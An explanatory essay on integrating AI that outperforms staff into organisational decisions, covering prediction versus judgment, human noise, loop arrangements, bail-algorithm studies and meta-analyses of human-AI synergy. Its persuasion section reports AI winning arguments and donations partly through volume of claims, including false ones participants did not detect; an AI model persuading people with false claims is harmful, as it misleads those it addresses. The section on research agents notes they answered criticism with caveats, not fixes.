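# Integrating AI that outperforms people into the decisions of fallible organisations

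## The problem: a better machine inside an imperfect organisation

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies decide large numbers of individual cases, and many now have software that does some of that work more accurately than their staff. The staff usually still have the authority to decide, but they must also check the software and are blamed when a case goes wrong. Economists, psychologists and lawyers have asked whether this arrangement makes sense once the software is better at the task. One simple answer is that the software should decide alone if it makes fewer mistakes.

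The question matters more as firms move from software that produces a score to AI agents. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, define agents as systems, built on large general-purpose AI models, that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Their survey for the consultancy McKinsey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 participants. Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier; among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. No more than 12 per cent of respondents reported scaling agents in any single function. These figures measure how widely firms use agents, not how much the agents decide, since a firm can scale agents while its staff approve everything they produce.

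The common precaution is to give a person the last word. According to The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column of March 2026, Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The columnist understands the appeal but doubts that this works as well as people expect, because reviewers face more output than they can examine and tend to trust it.

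### The parts of a decision

A bank considering a loan application has to predict how likely the applicant is to default. It also has to weigh the stakes, including the interest on a repaid loan, the loss on a default and whatever value it puts on keeping a good customer. It then chooses whether to approve the loan, and acts on that choice by paying out the money or sending a refusal letter. Afterwards it has to answer for the result to the applicant and perhaps to a regulator.

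When one loan officer did all of this, nobody had much reason to separate the parts. Machine prediction changed that. *AI is not magic*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), states that "a prediction is not a decision."

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, give the distinction a mathematical form. A decision-maker picks an action x without knowing the true state of the world θ (here, whether the applicant will repay). A prediction s changes the probabilities of the possible states to F(θ | s), and the decision-maker picks the x with the highest expected payoff:

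max over x of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s)

Standard decision theory assumes that we know the function u, which gives the payoff of each action in each state. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption and use "judgment" for the effort of finding out what u is. Their example is a card payment that may be fraudulent. If the bank knew which payments were honest, it would approve those and refuse the others. When it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to let a thief through.

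An example with invented numbers shows how the same prediction can lead to different decisions. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. Approving a loan is profitable on average if the probability of default is below about 14 per cent. If the managers decide that a customer who repays is worth a further $500 in later business, the cut-off rises to 20 per cent. The bank would refuse an applicant with a 17 per cent risk of default under the first valuation and approve the same applicant under the second. A more accurate model would improve the 17 per cent estimate but would not settle which cut-off to use. Even if the AI predicts defaults better than anyone at the bank, that does not give it the authority to decide how much risk the bank should accept.

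Agrawal and colleagues made the modelling assumption in 2019 that only people can supply judgement, because they saw no way for an AI to work out a payoff function that resides with humans. That assumption is less safe now that language models produce plausible rankings of outcomes. But a system that correctly guesses what the bank's directors would prefer still doesn't have their right to set the policy.

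People also don't have to exercise judgement afresh in every case. The directors can do the weighing once, when they set the cut-off, and the software can then predict, choose and act on each file. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists credit approvals among the decisions for which organisations increasingly rely on automation.

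Radiology shows the mistake of treating prediction as the whole job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that it was no longer worth training radiologists. Agrawal and colleagues consider a machine that reports a liver mass as 66.6 per cent likely to be benign, 33.3 per cent likely to be malignant and 0.1 per cent likely not to be real. Somebody still has to compare a biopsy with doing nothing under each possibility. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether this should be a radiologist, another physician or a member of some new profession, so even if a person must make the decision, it may not be the person who makes it today.

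### Bias and noise

The case for the machine depends on how well people do the same work, and people are less consistent than their employers tend to believe. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a 2021 McKinsey Quarterly interview, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony distinguish two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias is the average error over many judgements. Noise is unwanted variability, which occurs when different people judge the same case differently or one person judges it differently on different days. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) compare the two to faults in a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased but not noisy, while a scale that gives different readings when the same person steps on it twice is noisy.

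A standard identity in statistics connects the two. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Imagine insurance adjusters who overvalue a certain kind of claim by $500 on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000. Their mean squared error is 250,000 plus 4,000,000. A formula that overvalues every such claim by exactly $1,000 has a mean squared error of 1,000,000. It has twice the bias and less than a quarter of the error.

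Crude rules can beat experts. Kahneman and colleagues report that in several hundred comparisons over 60 years, algorithms were more accurate than people about half the time and roughly tied with them in the rest. They attribute this advantage mainly to consistency, since a formula returns the same output for the same input. But many language models draw their answers partly at random, so a firm that uses one should check whether it treats the same file the same way twice.

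Kahneman and colleagues measured noise among staff at two financial firms with what they call a noise audit. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals at one firm and 50 at the other independently put a dollar figure on the cases, without knowing that the exercise was about reliability. For each pair of employees, the researchers divided the difference between the two figures by their average, so assessments of $600 and $1,000 differ by 50 per cent. Executives had expected differences of 5 to 10 per cent, but the averages at the two firms were 48 and 60 per cent. Staff with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the median gap at an insurer was 55 per cent between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43 per cent between adjusters settling identical claims.

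Individuals also contradict themselves. Kahneman and colleagues cite software developers who estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, and whose estimates differed by 71 per cent on average. They also cite pathologists who rated the same biopsies twice, with a correlation of only 0.61 between the two ratings.

A noise audit measures disagreement, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer. This helps a bank, which waits years to see how a loan turns out and almost never learns what happened to the applicants it refused. But adjusters who all undervalued a claim by the same amount would get a perfect score. Removing noise also doesn't remove bias. Sibony acknowledges that an algorithm trained on biased human judgements may reproduce the bias, but he would check algorithms for it rather than abandon them.

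### Three arrangements, and the loop

An organisation that has such a system can arrange the work in three basic ways:

- **Human alone:** a person decides unaided.
- **AI alone:** the system decides without review.
- **Human with AI:** a person decides after seeing the system's output.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare the same three cases: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Comparing all three matters because a trial can show that staff do better with the AI than without it, but not whether they do better than the AI alone.

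Regulators and engineers more often talk about a person's place relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, produces an output and acts on it. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, defined the usual terms in its Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework of 2020. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person gives the command, as when a doctor consults an AI about an unfamiliar condition and then makes the diagnosis. With a human on the loop, or over it, the system runs while a person monitors it and can take control when something unexpected happens. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it. The PDPC's examples include an airline scheduling its flights from a machine's forecasts.

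At the bank, an officer in the loop approves each loan, which corresponds to human with AI. With everyone out of the loop, the system lends without anyone approving or watching, which corresponds to AI alone. An officer on the loop watches approvals go through and can stop one. This is a mixture of the two, because the system decides alone whenever the officer does not step in. DBS Bank in Singapore put people on the loop for its anti-money-laundering model and left the model free to classify transactions, Computer Weekly reported.

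To help organisations choose, the PDPC offers a grid whose axes are the probability and severity of harm from a decision. It says organisations may also consider whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible, which it is not in high-speed financial trading. Neither axis compares the system's errors with those of the staff it would replace.

The labels describe procedure, and actual practice can differ. The EDPS argues that if an officer accepts a recommendation mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person formally made it.

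### The argument for letting the AI decide alone

If people are this noisy and the software is better, why keep them in the decision at all? Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The AI makes fewer errors on the task as measured.
2. The measured task is the decision the organisation faces.
3. Adding a person does not reduce errors further.
4. The organisation cannot bring people in only where they help.
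5. Nothing besides accuracy requires a person.

Therefore the AI should decide alone.

Premise 1 would be false if loan officers made fewer or less costly mistakes than the system on a fair sample of the bank's own applications. The premise has become harder to dismiss. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that between 2023 and 2026 leading systems overtook documented expert results on a growing set of bounded, well-specified tasks, but that the same systems perform less well in use than on benchmarks.

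Premise 2 fails if the test leaves out part of the decision. A test of default prediction, for instance, does not cover how much to lend or on what terms.

Premise 3 is false if an officer who sees the system's output corrects more mistakes than she introduces. People with AI often do worse than the AI alone, contrary to common sense, and the EDPS warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes.

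Even if officers make things worse on average, they may do better on some applications. Premise 4 is false if the bank can recognise those applications beforehand and send only them to a person. Kahneman and colleagues are enthusiastic about algorithms but would still let managers override one in clear-cut cases, which assumes that managers can tell which cases are clear-cut.

Premise 5 is false if a person would still have to take part even if the machine made no errors, perhaps because the law requires it or because somebody must answer for the decision. Some decisions also get part of their meaning from who makes them. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) gives the examples of a chief executive who personally owns the decision to close a plant, and a senior clinician who discusses irreversible options with a cancer patient. A routine loan refusal seems less like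 these cases, though the applicant may think it matters who decides.

The conclusion needs all five premises, but some people infer it from the first alone, as Hinton did in his remark about radiologists. However, rejecting a premise does not automatically return the decision to a person. If premise 3 fails, the bank has a reason to assign an officer to every application. If only premise 4 fails, it has a reason to assign one to some of them. If premise 5 fails, the person the bank needs may never look at an individual application before the decision. She may be the director who sets the cut-off, or the manager who has to explain a refusal.

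## What it means for an AI to outperform people

The first premise of the argument is that the AI makes fewer errors on the task as measured. This is often easy to establish, because even crude formulas can match or beat trained professionals. It is harder to establish the second premise, that the measured task is the decision the organisation faces.

### Simple rules against experts

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a patient would recover or a released prisoner would reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the information and forms an overall judgement, while in mechanical prediction a fixed formula combines it. Meehl reviewed about twenty studies and found almost none in which the experts predicted better.

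*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the experts did so in only 6 to 16 per cent. The pattern held across tasks and levels of expert experience. Experts did relatively worse when they had also interviewed the person. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), covering 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. The usual result is therefore a tie or a modest win for the formula, but even a tie may be enough to justify using the formula in an organisation that pays its experts by the hour.

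Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed in 1979 that the formula did not need good weights. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past data, but Dawes examined cruder formulas, including ones that count every predictor equally. In one of his examples, judges at the University of Illinois made predictions of students' grade averages that had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula that imitated each judge's weighting of the evidence reached 0.50, and one with equal weights reached 0.60.

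The imitations beat the judges because they removed the noise. To see how much this can matter, think of a loan officer's ratings as a stable policy plus a random part. If the random part has nothing to do with who repays, then

accuracy of the officer = accuracy of her policy × her consistency

where accuracy is the correlation with repayment, and consistency is the correlation between her actual ratings and her own policy. An officer whose policy has an accuracy of 0.50 and whose consistency is 0.66 ends up with an accuracy of 0.33. A formula that copies the policy and drops the random part gets the full 0.50, although it knows nothing that she doesn't.

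Crude weights reduce accuracy only slightly because good predictors tend to be correlated. Suppose income and savings, measured on the same scale, have a correlation of 0.5. A score that counts income twice as heavily as savings has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that counts them equally, so the two rank applicants almost identically. An expert's inconsistency can reduce accuracy much more than a rule's crude weights do. *Psychological AI* describes a recent method, built on the same idea, for predicting whether defendants will turn up in court. The method selects some predictors, fits a regression and then rounds the weights.

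In these studies, people still decided which facts to record and whether each counted for or against the applicant. Dawes thought that people were good at this. They were worse at combining the facts.

### Better than whom?

Software can outperform a bank's average loan officer and still do worse than its best one. It can also outperform every officer working alone and do worse than the bank's whole process, in which an officer phones an employer to check a salary and passes doubtful files to a senior colleague. If the bank plans to replace that process, it needs to compare the software with the process as a whole.

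Published comparisons often test an AI against people other than those who normally make the decision. COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool used in American courts, predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts how Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time and COMPAS 65 per cent, which cast doubt on the tool's value. The paper repeated the experiment with similar results, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment may have overstated how well people predict in practice. Even the version without feedback tested laypeople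 reading summaries, so a court could not infer from it that the tool predicts better than its own judges.

Comparisons can also overstate how well an AI performs. Margondai and colleagues discuss a system that diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent of 304 published medical cases correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. The cases were unusually difficult and the physicians were generalists. The researchers, who had ties to the system's developer, did not let the physicians search the internet or consult colleagues, both of which a hospital doctor with a puzzling patient would do. The time allowed also matters. On a set of research-engineering problems, the best agents in a comparison published in 2025 scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

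*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with an unusually well-chosen range of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than 132 ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points more than the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also moved opinion 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes.

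Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person in all four groups was, and found nobody who reliably exceeded the AI's average. The AI therefore outperformed both the average person and the best people they could find, at least in text conversations between strangers.

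### What the measure leaves out

The same experiments show that whether an AI outperforms people can depend on how they are compared. The AI wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI had won by saying more in the time available, which is still a real advantage because an organisation wouldn't impose such limits.

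Conversations with more checkable factual claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This matters for a charity thinking of replacing its fundraisers. In another of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. A charity that counted only donations would find that the AI was more than three times as effective, but not whether it had told donors the truth, which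 the charity presumably cares about and may have a legal duty to ensure.

The results also depend on when they are measured. When participants were given a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. In the opinion experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human effect was no longer detectable by then, so the AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. This decline may not matter to a campaign that contacts voters the day before an election, but it should matter to a charity that wants regular donors.

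At the bank, a model may minimise defaults by refusing young applicants with short credit histories, some of whom would have become good customers. The directors may also want to treat different groups of applicants fairly or keep lending in a region during a recession. If the score omits these aims, an officer who pursues them will appear to be making mistakes.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Even with the right measure, a bank that tests software on its old files has repayment records only for the people its officers lent money to. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past human decisions selected which cases have a known outcome.

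Courts have the same difficulty with bail, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied in detail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail until the trial. Using records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, the researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would fail to appear in court. They trained it on some of the defendants whom judges had released, using facts such as age, current charge and criminal record, and could check its predictions on other released defendants. But a jailed defendant can't miss a court date, so the records don't show whether he would have missed one if released.

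An invented example shows how this can mislead. A judge meets 100 defendants whose files look identical. She releases 60 who seem reliable, and 6 of them fail to appear. She jails the other 40, of whom 16 would have failed to appear. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants estimates the risk at 10 per cent for everyone with that file, but the true figure for all 100 is 22 per cent. The algorithm may recommend releasing all 100, and on the available data that may look more sensible than the judge's decisions.

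Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with the problem partly by using differences between judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, point out that judges decide differently from one another, and that even the same judge decides differently from day to day. This inconsistency is bad for defendants, but differences between judges are useful to researchers because New York courts assigned cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants.

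Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and let the algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to jail. All 90 actually went free, so their outcomes are known. The researchers count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear in court and compare that with the number among the 80 the strict judge released. If the algorithm's group has fewer failures, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. In the actual data, the algorithm chose better.

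This comparison cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges jail. To estimate the effect of letting it make every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. They then checked how much the results changed if the jailed defendants were riskier than that. Most of what they counted as crime was failure to appear in court. In the main simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

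Judges released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. This evidence against the judges does not depend on assumptions about missing outcomes. The researchers also found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. That makes it harder to defend the judges by saying that they were pursuing aims the algorithm ignored, though it cannot rule out every other aim. The gains are estimates of what an algorithm would achieve alone, and judges given its recommendations might not follow them.

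### Averages and rare failures

An error rate gives every error the same weight. Suppose an insurer's staff make mistakes on 500 of every 10,000 claims, at a cost of $1,000 each. Its new software makes 200 mistakes. Of these, 190 also cost $1,000, but in each of the other 10 the software pays out $100,000 on a fraudulent claim that any adjuster would have questioned. The software makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the staff, but its mistakes cost $1.19 million, compared with $500,000 for theirs.

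A short trial could easily miss a rare but serious failure. If such a failure occurs once in 1,000 insurance claims, a trial of 500 claims has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none. An insurer would need roughly 3,000 claims without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 1,000.

The best-known measure of AI agents' ability to do long tasks is the time horizon, estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a system can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A system succeeds half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent time horizon, and four times in five on tasks at its 80 per cent horizon.

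The horizon shrinks quickly as the required reliability rises. If a system is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h)

where h is its 50 per cent horizon. For an imaginary agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours, the formula gives these limits:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 12 hours |
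| 80 per cent | 3.9 hours |
| 95 per cent | 53 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 10 minutes |

Real systems may not follow this curve exactly. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of METR's data that puts the 80 per cent horizon at about a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, which would be three hours for this agent. They add that the horizon at near-perfect reliability is much shorter still and much more uncertain.

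A manager can use the 50 per cent figure if failures are obvious and easy to recover from. A programmer whose tests show that the agent's code doesn't work can throw it away and run the agent again. If failures are hard to spot, somebody has to find the one result in five that is wrong even at the 80 per cent figure, so the comparison should include the time spent checking. Neither figure measures how much damage a failure does. METR's tasks come mainly from software and research engineering, so a bank cannot use them to estimate how reliably an agent would handle its loans.

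### Carrying out the work and judging it

Many tests of AI agents give them a fixed target, such as making a program run faster, and score the result automatically. Real projects also require someone to decide what is worth trying and when to give up. An agent that is very good at reaching a fixed target may be poor at making these decisions.

To test this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two research papers, but not their findings. The papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

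The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the researchers' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

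The logs show where the agents' judgement failed. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but chose an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, often because of small experiments that could not have settled the matter, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later found. The agents needed to redesign the research, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

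Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample and that the reviewers may have preferred their own methods, because they knew an AI had written the work and had spent months answering the same questions themselves. The researchers repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw similar failures. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

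If such agents score well on engineering tasks, an organisation has reason to give them engineering work, but little evidence about whether they should choose the research direction. Similarly, in more ordinary work, an agent may build a flawless financial model of a proposed acquisition without noticing that the company is buying the wrong firm.

### What an organisation would have to measure

Before a bank claims that its software outperforms its staff, it should write down the decision it intends to hand over. The directors should also put a price on each kind of error before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose prices that favour the system they have already bought.

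The bank can then take a random sample of new applications and have the staff and the software decide each one separately, without seeing the other's answer. The staff should follow their usual process, with their normal time, information and access to colleagues, while the software decides alone. The bank should compare both the number of errors and their total cost, and examine the most expensive ones individually. It should also count the cost of preparing files for the software and checking its work. Margondai and colleagues note that a popular claim that AI does professional tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper leaves these costs out.

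To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the bank could approve a small random share of them, if the law allows it. It would lose money on some of these loans, and it should keep them small enough that defaulting does borrowers little harm. Where such experiments are unacceptable, as they might be with violent defendants, an organisation can use differences between strict and lenient staff, as Kleinberg and colleagues did, provided that it assigns cases to staff more or less at random.

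Someone other than the vendor should run the comparison. The bank will have to repeat it, because the applicants will change and the vendor will update the model. If officers have stopped deciding loans unaided by then, the bank will need to set aside a random share of applications for them to decide without the software. Otherwise it will no longer know how well its staff would have done.

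## Whether a person adds anything to a better AI

The third premise of the argument is that adding a person to the AI does not reduce errors further. Two large reviews have pooled roughly 160 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and people with AI. On average, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. This is surprising because a loan officer who sees the software's estimate can also use her own knowledge, and she could always copy the estimate, so she ought to do at least as well as the software.

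### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a bank tests the three arrangements on 1,000 loan applications. Officers alone make 200 mistakes, the software alone makes 120, and officers who see the software's output make 150. The officers made 50 fewer mistakes with the software than without it, which researchers call augmentation. But the bank would have avoided another 30 mistakes by leaving the officers out. Synergy means that people with AI do better than both people alone and the AI alone, so here it would require fewer than 120 mistakes. If H, AI and HAI stand for the performance of people, the AI and the two together, then

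augmentation: HAI > H

synergy: HAI > max(H, AI)

Officers could produce these results while using the software fairly sensibly. Say they overturn 40 of its 120 wrong answers and 70 of its 880 right ones. They reject a third of the wrong answers and only 8 per cent of the right ones, so they are much better than chance at spotting mistakes. They still add 30 mistakes overall, because the software is right far more often than it is wrong. If the software made only 20 mistakes and the officers overturned the same proportions, they would fix about 7 mistakes and add about 78.

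Some medical researchers think physicians with AI should be compared with physicians working alone, not with AI alone. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the comparison that matters in practice, partly because regulators require human oversight. The comparison is reasonable for a hospital that could not let the AI decide anyway, but it assumes that a person must take part, which is the subject of premise 5.

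Researchers also sometimes treat augmentation as if it were synergy. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* claims that a growing body of evidence shows people and AI together outperforming either alone. One of its examples is a study in which AI drafts helped radiologists report on chest X-rays faster and miss less. This is good evidence of augmentation, but radiologists using the drafts may still be less accurate than the AI alone.

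### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to report how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone, and how the two performed together. Many experiments tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments gave 370 results.

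The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and quality, so the researchers converted each result into a common unit called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The standard deviation describes how much scores vary from person to person. If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the software raises their average by 5 points, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

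People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, about 74 per cent of people with AI did better than the average person without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

This average combines two opposite results. In the 121 comparisons where people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). In the 249 where the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The second result is the relevant one for the argument for letting the AI decide alone, because premise 1 assumes that the AI is better. The set-up also resembles the bank's, since in more than 95 per cent of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

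Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with AI 69 per cent, so they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

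The kind of task mattered too. In most comparisons, participants made decisions by choosing among options or giving a number, and these comparisons showed a loss (g = −0.27). The 34 comparisons in which participants created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. At the bank, approving a loan is a decision, while drafting a refusal letter is closer to creation.

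Synergy can also disappear as AI improves. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy beats the model only if people know things the model does not, and Recchia and colleagues expect that advantage to shrink as models improve.

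### The update for generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative AI, which produces text, code or images. In October 2026 the same researchers published a second review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the earlier studies. AI agents carry out its meta-analysis and repeat it as new papers appear.

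Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). When the researchers removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to g = −0.20.

The estimate of the loss rests on much less evidence. Only 54 of the 451 experiments tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well. If so, these experiments would make synergy look rarer than it is. The 2024 review does not have this gap, because it included only experiments that tested the AI alone.

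Vaccaro and colleagues also found more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031) in experiments that divided the labour, with people and AI handling different parts of a task. The 2024 review had found only three such experiments, with mixed results. In one, physical therapists corrected the features of a patient's movement that the AI relied on, and the AI then produced the assessment. The assessment was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the AI alone and 75 per cent for the therapists. In another, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results were slightly worse than summaries people had written from scratch.

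The newer finding does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. Experimenters chose which tasks to divide, and they may have chosen tasks that split easily into a part that suits people and a part that suits AI. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so they could not distinguish the effect of dividing the work from the effects of the tasks, participants or software that went with it. They also did not correct for testing many features. Among 20 features with no effect, one on average will have a p-value below 0.05. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore treat division of labour as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

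The review's method also calls for some caution. Agents running on OpenAI's models screened 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, as did a separate agent running on a model from Anthropic. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of those based on full papers, and it found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. But a check of 30 papers could find no mistakes even if the true error rate were nearly 10 per cent, and models from different companies may misread a paper in the same way. Reassuringly, the result resembles that of the 2024 review, for which people collected the data.

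### Reasons to doubt the averages

Both reviews combine very different experiments, and those differences, rather than chance, account for more than 90 per cent of the variation in each review's results. Among decision tasks in the 2024 review that measured accuracy, people working with AI beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Losses were therefore more common, but not by much, and the bank can't use the average to predict what its own officers will do.

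The comparison is also slightly biased against people with AI. Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the two together are each right 80 per cent of the time, and that an experiment measures each figure with a typical error of 3 percentage points. If the researchers use the higher of the first two measurements as the benchmark, chance will raise it to about 81.7 per cent on average. People with AI will then appear to do about 1.7 points worse, even though they are equally accurate. This bias is greatest when people and the AI are about equally good and nearly vanishes when one is much better, so it is unlikely to explain the whole loss in cases where the AI is clearly better. The gains in cases where people were better appeared despite this bias.

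The dates of the experiments raise a further doubt. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. The estimates were −0.56 for 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues see the rise in the estimates as a possible sign of progress, perhaps because researchers had begun to design for synergy.

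But the mix of tasks may have changed instead. In 2020 and 2021, people with AI did slightly worse than the AI alone, while in 2022 and 2023 they did much better (g = 0.82 and 0.67). Their advantage over people alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022. One would expect this pattern if the later experiments more often used tasks at which people were better than the AI. The loss in the 2026 update also makes it harder to argue that the problem was disappearing.

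Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people no real chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 review. In the typical study, participants had one session and no practice, judged about 30 cases and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included a version in which participants did find out.

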